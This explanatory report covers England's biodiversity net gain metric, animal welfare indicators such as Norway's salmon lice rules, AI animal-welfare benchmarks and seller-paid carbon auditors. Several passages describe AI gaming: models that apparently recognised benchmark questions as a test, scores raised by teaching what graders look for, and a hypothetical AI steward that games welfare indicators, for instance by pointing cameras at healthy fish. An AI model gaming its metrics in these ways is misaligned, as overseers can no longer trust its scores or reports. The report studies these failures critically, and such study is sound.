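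Distinctiveness depends on the type of habitat, including how rare it is and how many species it supports. The score is 0 for the lowest band, 2 for low, 4 for medium, 6 for high and 8 for internationally scarce habitats. Condition usually runs from 1 (poor) to 3 (good). Strategic significance is normally 1, but planned work gets 1.15 if it matches the proposal for that location in the local nature recovery strategy, which maps conservation priorities.

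The score for new or improved habitat is also lower if the habitat is hard to create, takes years to mature, or is far from the damage. Habitat in the same planning authority or natural landscape area as the development counts in full. Habitat in a neighbouring area counts for 75%, and habitat farther away for 50%.

Suppose a developer buys ten hectares of species-poor grassland, builds on seven of them and promises to turn the other three into a good meadow. Before the deductions for difficulty and time, the scores are:

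| Land | Area | Distinctiveness | Condition | Strategic significance | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grassland today | 10 hectares | 2 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Buildings and roads | 7 hectares | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| Promised meadow | 3 hectares | 4 | 3 | 1.15 | 41.4 |

The developer needs 22 units and has 41.4, so the plan would pass even if the deductions removed 45% of the developer's units. Measured in units, biodiversity has increased, although 70% of the grassland is gone.

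This could be an improvement, because a small rich meadow may well support more wildlife than a large poor field. But the metric treats one hectare of the medium habitat in good condition as equal to six hectares of the low habitat in poor condition, and that ratio doesn't come from counting the animals and plants on either. A bird that needs five hectares of open grass can't use a three-hectare meadow. Defra describes the units as a proxy for biodiversity and asks developers to maintain the extent of habitat, but the metric doesn't set a minimum area for the replacement.

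The improvement also depends on the meadow reaching the condition that the developer expects. An English council approves the plan based on that expectation, whereas a carbon registry waits for reported results. If the meadow ends up in poor condition, it will be worth 3 × 4 × 1 × 1.15 = 13.8 units, fewer than the field it replaced.

The metric gives developers a reason to avoid the best habitats. Government guidance, *Calculate biodiversity value with the statutory biodiversity metric*, gives the example of a site where building on woodland would lose 20 units and building on modified grassland only 8. It also advises developers to repeat the calculation as they refine their plans. That can help them find a less damaging layout, but it will also help them find the layout that reaches the target with the least land.

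### Trading rules and exemptions

England doesn't rely on the units alone to decide what can replace what. The trading rules for habitats measured by area are:

| Distinctiveness of the lost habitat | What can replace it |
|---|---|
| Low | Any habitat in the same band or a higher one |
| Medium | A medium habitat of the same broad type, or any habitat in a higher band |
| High | The same type of habitat |
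| Very high | The same type if possible, under terms discussed with the planning authority |

The plan for the ten hectares passes because the grassland is in the low band. If it had been in the high band, no meadow of another type could have replaced it, however many units the meadow scored. Hedgerows and watercourses have separate units, so a developer can't make up for a lost stream by planting a wood. The metric excludes losses of irreplaceable habitats, such as ancient woodland, and developers must agree specific compensation for them.

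These rules prevent many bad exchanges but don't always protect the amount of habitat. Suppose a developer owns four hectares of high-distinctiveness woodland in poor condition, worth 4 × 6 × 1 = 24 units. If the developer fells half of it and improves the rest to moderate condition, the remaining woodland is worth 2 × 6 × 2 = 24 units, again before deductions. The developer has replaced the loss with the same type of woodland, as the rules require, but now has half as much of it. Defra recognises that this can happen and says developers should also consider planting new woodland. The trading rules also apply only until the developer has made up the loss, so the extra 10% can come from any habitat measured in the same kind of unit.

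Many developments don't have to use the metric. Defra's *Biodiversity Net Gain* (2026) lists rule changes that took effect for new planning applications on 6 August. Sites of 0.2 hectares or less are now exempt, as are temporary developments of up to five years, unless they harm habitats on a national priority list. A separate exemption for people who build their own homes has ended. Developers of small projects that still have to comply can now buy units elsewhere without first trying to improve their own site. The requirement has also covered major infrastructure projects since 2 November.

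Bristol Tree Forum's *Small sites, big losses* (2026) examined 505 developers' plans from 59 planning authorities and found that the 0.2-hectare exemption removes roughly half of all development sites from the scheme. According to *UK Government weakens biodiversity rules in favour of developers* (2026), by the bird conservation charity RSPB, the October Budget announced another exemption for housing on previously developed sites of up to 1.5 hectares, whatever their value to wildlife. The RSPB objects that such land can be rich in species. For example, Canvey Wick, a former oil refinery, has 3,200 species.

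The RSPB also reports that around 86% of planning applications claimed an exemption in the scheme's first year. Many relied on a rule for developments that affect very little habitat, and the charity says developers widely abuse that rule. The exempt share of habitat could be much lower than 86%, though, because small sites each take up little land. Defra argues that exempting small sites lets officials concentrate on the larger developments that do most of the damage.

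Councils can still aim for more than 10%. Planning policy published in August told them not to, but the Lifescape Project's *Lifescape secures significant clarifications from the Government* reported in November that councils' legal powers had not changed. Lifescape, a campaign group, had threatened to take the government to court.

Defra also plans to change the metric. Under proposals in an earlier Defra post, also called *Biodiversity Net Gain* (2026), developers could use a substitute when nobody is selling units of open mosaic habitat, a patchwork of bare ground and plants often found on old industrial sites. This would make such sites easier to build on, but what developers pay for would match what they destroy less closely.

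### What offsets have delivered

Defra, the department responsible for the English scheme, forecasts that it will prevent the loss of 6,000 to 10,000 hectares of habitat a year. The scheme is too new for most of the promised habitats to have matured.

Older schemes elsewhere usually aim for "no net loss", meaning that gains at the offset site at least equal the damage. Wauchope and colleagues cite several reviews which found that most of the offsets evaluated missed this aim, though the evidence was limited.

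*Biodiversity offsets, their effectiveness, and their role in a Nature-Positive future* (Maron, von Hase and colleagues) describes three ways offsets fail. Many damaging projects are never required to offset their damage. Some rules require too little, so even a developer who follows them perfectly leaves nature worse off. And some developers don't deliver what they promised, or the habitat doesn't develop as planned.

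How much an offset adds depends heavily on its type. An avoided-loss offset protects existing habitat that someone might otherwise have destroyed, while a restoration offset creates or improves habitat. Maron and colleagues report that robust evaluations found no additional gain from avoided-loss offsets in New South Wales, and little in neighbouring Victoria. Offsets that aimed to increase vegetation on land that started with little of it produced additional growth. In the United States, most of the wetland created under a similar scheme probably wouldn't exist without the scheme, but the researchers couldn't assess the wetland's quality. In California, setting aside some sites for threatened species may have prevented improvements that would otherwise have happened there.

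Avoided-loss offsets share the main weakness of forest carbon credits, because their benefit depends on a forecast of destruction. Unlike those credits, they also achieve less the more reliably a country enforces its offset law. Protecting a wood that has a 50% chance of destruction appears to be worth half the wood, but it adds nothing overall if the law would have made whoever destroyed the wood pay for an equal replacement.

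England avoids this by requiring an improvement on what exists today. A developer can't earn units by protecting a wood and claiming that someone was about to cut it down. This stops sellers from exaggerating the threat to a habitat, but they can still be too optimistic about how good the new habitat will become.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns offsets that developers use to meet legal or planning requirements. Voluntary biodiversity credits have hardly any track record. *Biodiversity credits* (2025), a review by Wunder and colleagues, draws on 34 pilot projects and lessons from older schemes. The pilots show how people are designing credits, but it's too early to know whether the gains will last.

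### The dispute over simple units

Advocates of biodiversity credits usually start from the shortage of money. Schwerdtner Manez and Clifton cite an estimate that conservation needs another $598 billion to $824 billion to meet internationally agreed targets. Governments provide about 80% of current funding. Advocates argue that companies might pay more if they could buy something they can count, compare and report to shareholders. A unit that relies on weeks of specialist fieldwork would put most companies off.

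Critics reply that trade damages whatever the unit leaves out. Suppose two woods score 10 units each, and a village buries its dead in one of them. If the units are interchangeable, a developer will build on the burial ground if that land is cheaper. The same applies to a rare beetle that nobody surveyed, or to a path that animals use to cross between two forests. Adding metrics helps, but some things people value in a place are hard to express as numbers. Some critics also fear that markets reduce political support for stricter laws and public funding. Governments have sometimes used income from biodiversity markets to justify spending less of their own money.

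Wunder and colleagues describe a trade-off between these positions, in which simple metrics make credits easy to trade but metrics that represent biodiversity better cost more. They expect good credits to be more expensive than poor ones, which may limit the market's growth.

Legal obligations probably do far more to attract buyers than the convenience of a simple unit. Schwerdtner Manez and Clifton put total investment in voluntary credit schemes at about $8 million, on a 2023 estimate. Wauchope and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that biodiversity offsets generated $11.7 billion in the same year. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, but the second is more than a thousand times the first.

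The two groups also disagree about how companies will use the credits. Schwerdtner Manez and Clifton see them as a way to pay for conservation, not to compensate for damage elsewhere. Wauchope and colleagues consider this distinction partly artificial, because an international advisory panel on credits has listed offsetting as a possible use. They think credits can benefit nature only if buyers treat them as contributions and don't subtract them from the harm they cause.

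Maron and colleagues would keep offsets despite their poor record, because good alternatives are scarce and the prospect of paying for an offset sometimes persuades a developer to avoid the damage or cancel the project. They also argue that offsets look unusually bad partly because their numerical goals make failure easy to see. This is a good reason to keep using units to check whether developers have done enough, but it gives much less support to relying on units alone to decide which habitats can replace which.

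### A land-use planner that follows its coefficients

An AI agent rewarded in units of this kind would make whatever trades their exchange rates reward. In *RL-Driven Sustainable Land-Use Allocation for the Lake Malawi Basin*, Yao (2026) trained an agent to rearrange land uses in a simulation of a 25-kilometre square on the lake's western shore. At each step, the agent could convert up to five hectares from one use to another, and its reward was the resulting change in the landscape's total value.

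Part of that value came from a coefficient for each type of land, meant to give the dollar value of what an ecosystem provides to people, such as food, clean water and recreation. Yao took the ratios between land types from a global study and scaled them to a valuation of a wetland in southern Malawi.

| Land the agent could change | Value per hectare per year |
|---|---|
| Buildings | $295 |
| Crops | $246 |
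| Trees | $238 |
| Rangeland | $184 |
| Bare ground | $0 |

With these numbers, replacing a hectare of trees with buildings raises the value of the landscape by $57 a year. The 10,000 hectares of forest in the invented reserve would be worth $2.38 million a year as trees and $2.95 million as a town. A steward rewarded in this way would do best by replacing the whole forest.

Yao compared three versions of the reward. When the reward consisted only of land values, the agent expanded buildings aggressively, which Yao calls ecologically unrealistic. The second version added bonuses for keeping trees, crops and buildings in continuous blocks and for having trees beside water, and a penalty for having crops or buildings beside water. The agent clustered its buildings and put more trees along the shore. For the main version, Yao raised the value of crops by 35%, to $332, to represent farming methods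 that restore the soil. This made crops worth more than buildings, and the agent mainly turned rangeland and bare ground into cropland.

The agent roughly followed each reward it was given. The last change didn't depend on new information about the land or what farmers were doing there, because the higher value applied to every hectare of crops. The experiment shows that changing a single coefficient can change what an agent does with a landscape. Yao judged the plans by looking at maps of a single region, so the results don't establish which plan would be best for the people or wildlife around the lake.

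The bonuses involve similar judgements. Yao gave continuous cropland a weight of 4, continuous buildings 2 and continuous forest 1, and describes such weights as a way to express policy priorities. The lake has more than 1,000 species of cichlid fish found nowhere else. Trees on the shore may help the fish by keeping polluted water out of the lake, but no part of the reward counts the fish themselves, so the agent's score would stay the same if a species died out.

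Yao also set some limits that no reward could override. The agent could never put new crops or buildings next to the lake, just as England's trading rules block certain exchanges however well they score. This ban also applied in the version with land values alone, where the agent built elsewhere. Another limit would have ended a run if the land lost too much of its capacity to return water to the air, which trees do especially well. But Yao set the permitted loss at 100%, so this limit could never end a run.

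## Indicators of animal welfare and what they leave out

An operator who wanted Yao's planner to take account of the cichlids might also tell it to protect wildlife. But that could mean keeping an ecosystem in good condition, maintaining a species' numbers, or sparing individual animals pain, hunger and fear. These aims often coincide, since draining a lake is bad for all three, but they conflict when conservationists cull some animals to protect a species or an ecosystem.

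Suppose 500 feral pigs, descended from escaped farm animals, live in the invented reserve. They dig up tree seedlings and eat the eggs of a rare bird that nests on the ground. The steward has three plans to choose from:

| Plan | Young trees | Rare birds, now 200 | Pigs, now 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the pigs alone | Almost none survive | Fall to 50 | Stay at 500, many of them hungry in dry years |
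| Shoot all the pigs | Recover everywhere | Rise to 400 | Fall to zero, and some die slowly from bad shots |
| Fence off part of the forest | Recover inside the fence | Stay at 200 | Fall to 450, with less food for each |

A steward scored on the condition of the forest or the number of rare birds would shoot the pigs, while one scored on the total number of large wild animals would leave them alone. A steward scored on suffering would have to compare 500 deaths now with years of hunger, and decide how much weight to give the chicks. The instruction to protect wildlife doesn't determine which of these scores to use.

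### Ecocentric and sentientist answers

Ecocentrists value the whole living system, including plants and the processes that connect species. *Biospheric AI* (Korecki, 2024) argues for building this view into AI, and defines harm to the biosphere as a significant reduction in what it could become or, more simply, in the number of living beings it can support. Death isn't necessarily a harm on this view, because predators and parasites are part of how ecosystems work. An ecocentrist can therefore accept the cull, and might consider it a duty if the pigs would otherwise wipe out the bird.

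Korecki also offers an argument for people who care only about humans. Humans depend on the biosphere as an organ depends on a body, so harming the biosphere harms humans, and an AI that should not harm humans should not harm the biosphere either. This argument works well for large-scale deforestation but is much weaker for a single rare bird, whose loss might not affect any human's food, water or air.

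Sentientists give moral weight to every being that can feel, because only beings that feel have interests of their own. They would object to the comparison with a body because a pig, unlike a cell, loses things it cares about when it dies. They count a feral pig's pain as much as the same pain in a rare animal, and they give no weight to the bird's rarity in itself. Their view doesn't automatically rule out the cull, because a quick death may involve less suffering than starvation, and the pigs harm other animals. But it requires the steward to look for a less painful plan, such as contraception.

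Each view has an implication that supporters of the other find hard to accept. Ecocentrism seems to allow any amount of animal suffering as long as the ecosystem stays intact. Under sentientism, a forest seems to matter only for the animals in it, and the view could imply that a steward should stop wolves from killing deer. An operator can combine the two, for example by setting a minimum number of birds and then choosing the least painful way to reach it, but somebody has to choose that minimum.

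### What welfare indicators can establish

An operator who wants to include individual welfare needs a way to measure it. Resource-based indicators describe what people provide for an animal, such as space per hen, cage type or the oxygen in a fish tank. Animal-based indicators describe the animal itself, including its injuries, behaviour and survival.

A resource-based indicator can show that some kinds of good life are impossible. A hen can't spread her wings in a cage narrower than her wingspan, and an inspector can measure the cage before any hens arrive. But a hen in a spacious barn may still have a broken bone. Animal-based indicators can reveal the injury, though often not its cause, and they can mislead when the worst-affected animals drop out of the sample. If the most badly wounded fish in a cage die, the cage's average wound score improves.

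Death is the easiest outcome to count. *Norwegian Fish Health Report 2025* (Moldal, Wiik-Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) calls mortality objective and robust but notes that it misses illness and poor welfare that don't kill. Suppose 5% of the fish in one cage die quickly and the rest are healthy, while 2% die in a second cage and half the survivors have open wounds for months. Ranking welfare by mortality alone would put the second cage higher.

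None of these indicators measures experience directly. Researchers infer how animals feel from their bodies, behaviour and choices. A motionless fish could be calm or exhausted, and two fish with the same wound may not suffer equally. The inference can still be strong, as when an animal struggles to escape something that damages its tissues. It is weaker for good experiences. Moldal and colleagues report that indicators of positive welfare are often lacking, so assessors mostly look for injuries and other signs that something is wrong.

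### Norway's limit on salmon lice

Norway's precise indicator for salmon lice protects some fish at the expense of others. The lice are small parasites that feed on the skin and blood of salmon. They multiply in the open cages of fish farms, and their larvae drift out and infect wild fish. The main concern is for smolts, young wild salmon migrating from the rivers to the sea.

Norwegian salmon farmers must treat their fish before the average reaches 0.2 to 0.5 adult female lice per salmon, according to Norway's Institute of Marine Research. The lower limit applies for several weeks in spring, when young wild salmon, called smolts, swim past the farms. A second rule, the traffic light system, controls how much each stretch of coast can produce. The government rates each area green, yellow or red based on the estimated share of wild smolts that lice kill. Yellow means 10% to 30%, and farms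 in a red area may have to cut production.

The lice count is meant to protect wild salmon, and the traffic light system measures their survival, not how they feel. Farmed salmon benefit from fewer lice, but neither rule measures how the treatments affect them. The official indicator also leaves out wild sea trout and Arctic char. These fish stay near the coast longer than smolts do, and very high lice levels in the summers of 2024 and 2025 hit them particularly hard, according to Fish Farmer's *Fish health challenges just won't go away*.

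Lice per farmed fish is an imperfect proxy even for the threat to wild salmon. A farm with 200,000 fish and an average of 0.5 adult female lice per fish has 100,000 of these lice. A farm with a million fish and an average of 0.2 has 200,000, although its score is better.

Lice have become resistant to many medicines, so farmers now rely heavily on other treatments. In thermal delousing, workers crowd the salmon together, pump them out of the cage and expose them to seawater at 28 to 34 °C for up to 30 seconds. Mechanical systems remove lice with brushes or jets of water. Farmers can also bathe the fish in fresh water, which lice tolerate poorly, or combine methods.

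Thermal delousing removes lice best at the temperatures that are worst for the fish, and researchers have shown that those temperatures are painful. Moldal and colleagues describe a laboratory study in which rainbow trout exposed to hot water for 30 seconds showed clear signs of stress, most strongly at 32 to 34 °C, and many lost their balance. In the institute's 2025 survey of fish health staff and inspectors, a third said thermal treatment, when used alone, was usually done at 33 or 34 °C, down from 41% a year earlier.

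The methods also differ in their after-effects. Farms that had used thermal or mechanical delousing had a significantly higher risk of pasteurellosis, a bacterial disease, while those that had used fresh water did not. The national mortality figures don't separate deaths by treatment, but they can be set beside the amount of delousing:

| Farmed salmon at sea | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks of non-medicinal delousing, all farms | 3,163 | 3,918 |
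| Serious welfare incidents reported | 1,385 | 1,488 |
| Annual risk of death | 15.4% | 14.2% |

Delousing of farmed salmon reached a record in 2025, yet mortality fell for the second year running, from 16.7% in 2023. Some infectious diseases became less common, and survey respondents said greater experience and better equipment had reduced deaths from delousing. But 54.8 million farmed salmon died at sea in 2025. Companies that share their records, covering nearly half of all sites, attributed 33.5% of deaths to physical injuries, more than to any other cause. Fish health staff ranked injuries from delousing as the biggest welfare problem, as they have for eight years.

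The mortality figures leave out salmon that farms slaughter because they are judged unlikely to survive after delousing. The Norwegian Veterinary Institute, which publishes the annual report, has pointed out that farms slaughter many such fish. Most of them would soon have died anyway. Moldal and colleagues report concerns that having a slaughter boat beside the cages may also encourage farms to take more risks with weak fish.

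In Moja Norwegia's *The problem of Norwegian salmon returns* (2026), the animal protection group Dyrevernalliansen makes the broader accusation that farms increasingly record lost fish as "other" instead of "dead", which makes mortality look lower. That could distort the longer trend, but it probably doesn't explain the latest fall in recorded mortality, because Moldal and colleagues report about as many salmon under "other" in 2025 as in 2024.

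The salmon figures also exclude the wrasse and lumpfish that farms put in the cages to eat lice. Farms stocked about 19 million of these cleaner fish in 2025 and recorded 12.7 million deaths. Using them spares some salmon a painful treatment, but a steward scored only on salmon would count that benefit and ignore the cleaner fish deaths.

The effect of lice on wild fish became considerably worse in 2024, which may make the sacrifice harder to defend. The Institute of Marine Research rated the risk of high smolt mortality from lice as high in two of the 13 production areas, moderate in eight and low in three. A marine heatwave had helped lice multiply. This doesn't show that the limit is useless, because wild fish might have fared worse without the treatments.

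### How the rules are changing

Norway has started to regulate the treatments as well as the lice. Farms can apply to expand in yellow areas, or to avoid production cuts in red ones, if they meet stricter conditions. Until September 2023, those conditions didn't restrict non-medicinal delousing. They now allow up to six treatments per fish, although Moldal and colleagues found no public evidence that six is acceptable for welfare. Fish health staff have proposed a limit of three.

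The 42 sites that received this permission in two western areas averaged 3.8 treatment weeks a year, compared with 6.1 across those areas, so the conditions may reward farms that need less delousing. But some of the 42 had lost up to 4% of their fish a month, which would add up to about 39% over a year.

In May 2024 the Norwegian Food Safety Authority issued guidelines with thresholds for wounds and other welfare measures before, during and after delousing. The share of survey respondents who used the thresholds rose from 52% in 2024 to 78% in 2025, though some called them unrealistic. The authority had announced a ban on thermal delousing but did not impose it.

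The government now wants to cut mortality to 5% for all farmed fish but has given no date. It has also proposed replacing limits on the weight of fish in an area with quotas for lice larvae, and charging farms a levy linked to mortality. Larvae quotas would correct the flaw in counting lice per fish, and a levy would make farmers pay for some of the deaths that treatment causes. Parliament supported the general direction but postponed the most far-reaching measures until further studies are complete.

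### Testing what AI models say about animals

Most tests of how AI models treat animals score written answers. In the first version of AnimalHarmBench, language models answered thousands of questions, and other models judged whether each answer raised or lowered the risk of harm to animals. Sentient Futures' *AnimalHarmBench 2.0* explains that the developers replaced this version because a model could score well by refusing to answer, and because the scoring penalised help with illegal animal rescues but treated legal intensive farming as neutral.

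The second version, renamed ANIMA in May 2026, scores reasoning on 13 criteria, including whether an answer mentions harm to animals when the question doesn't, offers a less harmful alternative, and acknowledges uncertainty. A grading model marks each relevant criterion as met or not, and the score is the average, from 0 to 1. In Inspect Evals' *ANIMA*, four small models scored between 0.64 and 0.78. All four scored at least 0.92 on avoiding prejudice based on species and at most 0.34 on citing scientific evidence.

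Some of the criteria favour one side of the dispute over culling. Asked whether to save a farmed pig or a wild boar, one model chose the boar because losing it would do more ecological damage. The grader failed this answer for prejudice because the model's reason didn't depend on either animal's capacity to suffer. A sentientist would probably agree with the grader, but an ecocentrist would consider the reason relevant.

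The scores are also hard to interpret. *An empirical review of the Animal Harm Benchmark ANIMA* tested one model, Qwen3-32B, under instructions meant to produce extreme answers. The model still scored about 0.56 when told to be an "orthodox Cartesian dualist", who regards animals as machines without minds. It scored about 0.84 when told to reject discrimination between species, and 0.79 with no instructions, although it then often recommended animal products without mentioning welfare. The benchmark ranked the three versions correctly, but a reader could take 0.79 to mean that the answers were much safer than they were.

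CompassionBench is a public leaderboard for such tests, run by Compassion in Machine Learning (CaML). Two small AI models do the judging, according to CaML's *Open Welfare Alignment Evals for Frontier Models*. In results described in Faunalytics' *CompassionBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 came first, although its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had come last. CaML attributes the change to a new instruction about harm to animals in the document Anthropic uses to guide Claude's behaviour.

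The test's developers hope that AI companies will compete for higher scores, which would turn the measure into a target. Models given the criteria in advance get nearly perfect scores. The developers take this as a sign that the models have the necessary knowledge but don't use it by default. It also means that a company could raise a model's score by teaching it what graders look for. CaML raised a small Llama model's score from 0.555 to 0.723 by adding 3,000 artificial documents to its training data. That may be a real improvement, but CaML also helped write the test, so evidence from what the model does would be more convincing. In March 2026 the developers replaced five questions because models seemed to recognise them as a test.

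### Testing what AI agents do

In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) tested the actions of ten AI models by giving them a travel agent's tools and customer requests that never mentioned animal welfare. In one scenario, a customer wanted an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, and the agent could choose from seven options, including a bullfight, a tour of a farm that breeds fighting bulls and a flamenco show. The team wrote 13 scenarios and varied the prices, ratings and order of the options, which gave 156 results per model. A program checked what each agent bought, so no AI judge was needed.

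Choosing at random would have avoided harmful options 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided them 64.7% of the time, and the other nine models did significantly worse, with two at 19%. Changing the agent's instructions to describe a travel company that cares about "the people, animals, and places" involved raised these rates by 17 to 77 percentage points, and by 48 on average.

The team deliberately made a harmful option the best match for each request, so an agent that just did what the customer seemed to want would book the bullfight. Scores below chance therefore don't show that the models prefer cruelty. Nobody has yet measured what human travel agents would book. The finding is closer to the problem with the lice limit, since the agents served the stated objective and ignored a harm that nobody had mentioned.

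The models also didn't apply a consistent standard. They avoided a swim with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time but a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time. They tended to avoid activities when welfare made up a larger share of the public discussion about them, though 13 scenarios are too few to establish why. Bookings are also only a proxy for animal welfare. The team classified attractions by type and counted accredited sanctuaries as safe, but didn't examine the animals in any of them.

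### Whether more sensors would solve the problem

On farms, AI can observe the animals themselves. Some salmon farms use underwater cameras and image recognition to count lice and wounds, which lets them monitor many more fish without the stress of handling. Of 77 people in the Norwegian survey who had experience with these systems, 63 said the systems gave substantial support to professional decisions. Respondents also reported that accuracy varies between suppliers and that the software has trouble telling fresh wounds from healing ones. Some farms move cameras between cages, which makes it hard to follow any one group of fish over time.

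Morris and Peng propose taking measurement much further by training AI on data from environmental sensors and scientific models as well as on human preferences. They argue that damage is easier to ignore when nobody measures it. They also accept that better data can't settle conflicts between values, and warn that models may learn to repeat ecological language without learning the reasoning behind it.

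The usual objection is that people or agents can game each new indicator too. Suppose an AI steward runs a salmon farm and its operator, worried about too much delousing, adds three measures to the lice count:

| Added measure | Response that helps the fish | Response that mainly helps the score |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | Treat the fish more gently | Slaughter weak fish before they die |
| Wounds seen on camera | Prevent injuries | Remove injured fish, or point the camera at healthy ones |
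| Number of treatments | Prevent infections | Treat less often but with hotter water |

The responses in the last column aren't always bad. Killing a badly injured fish may be the kindest thing to do, but it doesn't undo the treatment that injured it.

Adding indicators can help even though the objection is right about each one alone, because one indicator can expose the gaming of another. If the steward slaughters weak fish early, recorded deaths fall but emergency slaughter rises. An operator can catch this by subtracting the planned harvest and the fish still in the cages from the number stocked. The remainder includes every lost fish, however the steward classifies it. Norwegian farms reported losing 67.5 million salmon at sea in 2025, nearly 13 million more than they recorded as dead.

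Checks work better when the steward has no control over them. Researchers at the Institute of Marine Research catch wild smolts in several fjords and count the lice on them. They also put young farmed salmon in small cages to see how many lice the fish pick up. A farm can't improve those results by moving its cameras. But measurement can't determine how many painful treatments of farmed salmon are justified to save one wild smolt, so an operator who includes both in a steward's score still has to choose the weights.

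Norway also relies on the judgement of veterinarians and fish health biologists, one of whom must prescribe every delousing. In a 2025 survey by their trade union, one in three fish health professionals worried about losing work if they disagreed with a farmer about whether the fish needed treatment.

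## Verification by auditors whom the seller pays

Carbon credit auditors have the same reason to worry as those fish health professionals. The project developer chooses the auditor, negotiates and pays the fee, and can hire a different firm next time, so a developer that stays in the market for years is a valuable client.

### What an audit can establish

*Beyond the Headlines*, Verra's reply to critics of this arrangement, defines the auditor's job narrowly as deciding whether a project has credibly followed the rules, rather than setting them.

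At the invented reserve, an auditor could confirm from satellite images that 50 hectares of forest disappeared last year, remeasure some trees to check the figure of 400 tonnes per hectare, compare the reference area with the methodology's criteria, and repeat the arithmetic. Every check could pass, and the reserve would still receive 60,000 credits when only 8,000 were real. If the methodology allows the inflated forecast behind those credits, an auditor who checks compliance has no grounds to reject it.

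Checking compliance still takes a lot of judgement. Auditors have to decide whether a reference area is similar enough to the project, whether a household survey is reliable, or whether a shortage of lenders would have stopped a wind farm. In *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025), Cynthia Giles, a former senior official at the US Environmental Protection Agency, told Mongabay that she had counted more than 100 judgements in a single audit.

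Small concessions can compound. If a project's total is the product of 20 figures, and the auditor accepts each one when it is 5% too high, the project receives 1.05²⁰, or about 2.65, times the credits it should. A reviewer who checked any one figure might see nothing wrong. In real calculations, some errors cancel out, but they are less likely to do so if the auditor has a reason to favor the seller.

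### Bribery, dependence and bias

Auditor capture occurs when an auditor's judgement serves the party it checks. This can happen in at least three ways. An auditor who takes a bribe knowingly signs a false report in return for something beyond the usual fee. An auditor who depends on a client's business may suspect that a figure is wrong but let it pass for fear of losing the next contract. An auditor with an unconscious bias interprets doubtful evidence in the client's favour and so believes the report.

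When sellers pay for audits, even an auditor of ordinary honesty can have a financial reason to approve doubtful claims. For example, a firm might have 40 clients, each worth $10,000 a year in profit. If it rejects a doubtful claim, it loses that client. If it approves the claim, it keeps the client but risks a year's suspension, which would cost it all $400,000. Rejecting the claim is more profitable only if the chance of suspension is above 2.5%. If four more clients would leave after hearing about the rejection, the chance has to be above 12.5%.

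Credit ratings provide some evidence of this. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

Unconscious bias is harder to deter, because the auditor doesn't think they have anything to hide. Duflo and colleagues also cite psychologists who suggest auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. A threat of suspension may make such an auditor more careful without making them less biased. It would be more useful to have someone else repeat the work without knowing what the client hoped to find.

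### Ninety-five over-credited projects

In *Auditors can't save carbon offsets*, Giles and Coglianese (2025) argue that auditors chosen and paid by developers cannot guarantee that credits are real. For a longer companion report, they collected 95 projects registered with Verra that earlier studies and news reports had found to be seriously over-credited. The projects protected forests, distributed cookstoves or changed how farmers grew rice.

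Of the 33 auditors active in December 2024, 21 (64%) had taken part in at least one of the 305 audits of these projects, so involvement was not limited to a few firms. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) cites this result as evidence against market participants' claim that audits show integrity.

Verra objected that Giles and Coglianese had picked projects they already knew to be bad, which made up less than 4% of the 2,485 it had registered. It also said that only four auditors had done most of the validations in which problems had come to light. In replies reprinted in REDD-Monitor's *Caveat emptor*, Giles and Coglianese said they had never presented the sample as representative.

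Both counts of auditors could be right, since 21 firms may have worked on the projects while four did most of the validating. But we can't tell much from the 64% about how careful those firms were. If 4% of all projects were bad and no auditor ever rejected one, a firm that audited 50 randomly chosen projects would have an 87% chance of approving at least one bad project. To tell careless firms from busy ones, we would need to compare each firm's share of the bad projects with its share of all projects.

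Verra's 4% counts only the projects that someone had already exposed, so it isn't a failure rate either. Researchers who have checked whole groups of forest projects have usually found that most were over-credited.

Verra argues more convincingly that the studies of its forest projects found fault with the methodologies, not the auditors. Even an independent, very strict auditor applying the old forest rules would have approved many of the same baselines. This defends the auditors well, but it also means that an audit doesn't show whether the tonnes are real. Giles and Coglianese point out that Verra itself has claimed that auditors ensure they are. The auditors' trade association replied that issuing credits is the registry's responsibility.

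Verra also says its own staff review every audit before it certifies a project or issues credits, and that they often find problems. If so, the 95 projects got past Verra's staff as well as the auditors. Some of Verra's improvements are too recent to be judged by these cases. It began scoring auditors' performance in 2024, and when it wrote its reply, no project had yet completed registration under the forest methodology it released in 2023.

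The study shows that bad projects were not confined to a few auditors. It doesn't show that having sellers pay auditors caused the over-crediting, because it has no comparison group of projects in which someone other than the seller chose and paid the auditor.

### The auditor that gained the most business

Joint Implementation, the smaller of the two Kyoto crediting schemes, provides better evidence of differences between auditors. Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, drew a random sample of 60 projects and judged whether each developer had made a plausible case for additionality. They had the necessary documents for 54. Bureau Veritas, the scheme's largest auditor, had approved the plans for 30 of these, and other auditors had approved the remaining 24.

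| Case for additionality | Approved by Bureau Veritas | Approved by other auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Not plausible | 77% | 12% |
| Questionable | 17% | 46% |
| Plausible | 6% | 42% |

The firm with the weaker record gained market share towards the end of the scheme's first period, in 2011 and 2012, and the projects whose results it verified produced 75% of all the credits. TÜV SÜD, a competitor, had approved the plans of 16% of projects, but the projects whose results it verified produced only 4% of the credits. People in the market told the researchers that auditors known for superficial checks generally charged less, so a developer could save money and avoid scrutiny by hiring one.

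These figures need some caution because the plausibility ratings are the researchers' own judgements, based on limited public documents, and the comparison doesn't adjust for country or type of project. Ukraine and Russia registered many implausible projects in 2012, just as Bureau Veritas was gaining business, so part of the gap may reflect where it worked. *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts* (Carbon Pulse, 2015) reports that a Bureau Veritas spokeswoman said on the day the study came out that she was not aware of it and would aim to respond.

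Auditors faced little risk of punishment for a bad approval. About 97% of the credits came through a procedure that let the host country set its own rules. Most host countries used auditors accredited by a United Nations committee, but the committee supervised only the work those auditors did under a separate, international procedure. When one market participant complained that Bureau Veritas was too lax, the committee could do nothing because the projects came under national rules. In the example of the firm with 40 clients, this is like reducing the chance of suspension to zero.

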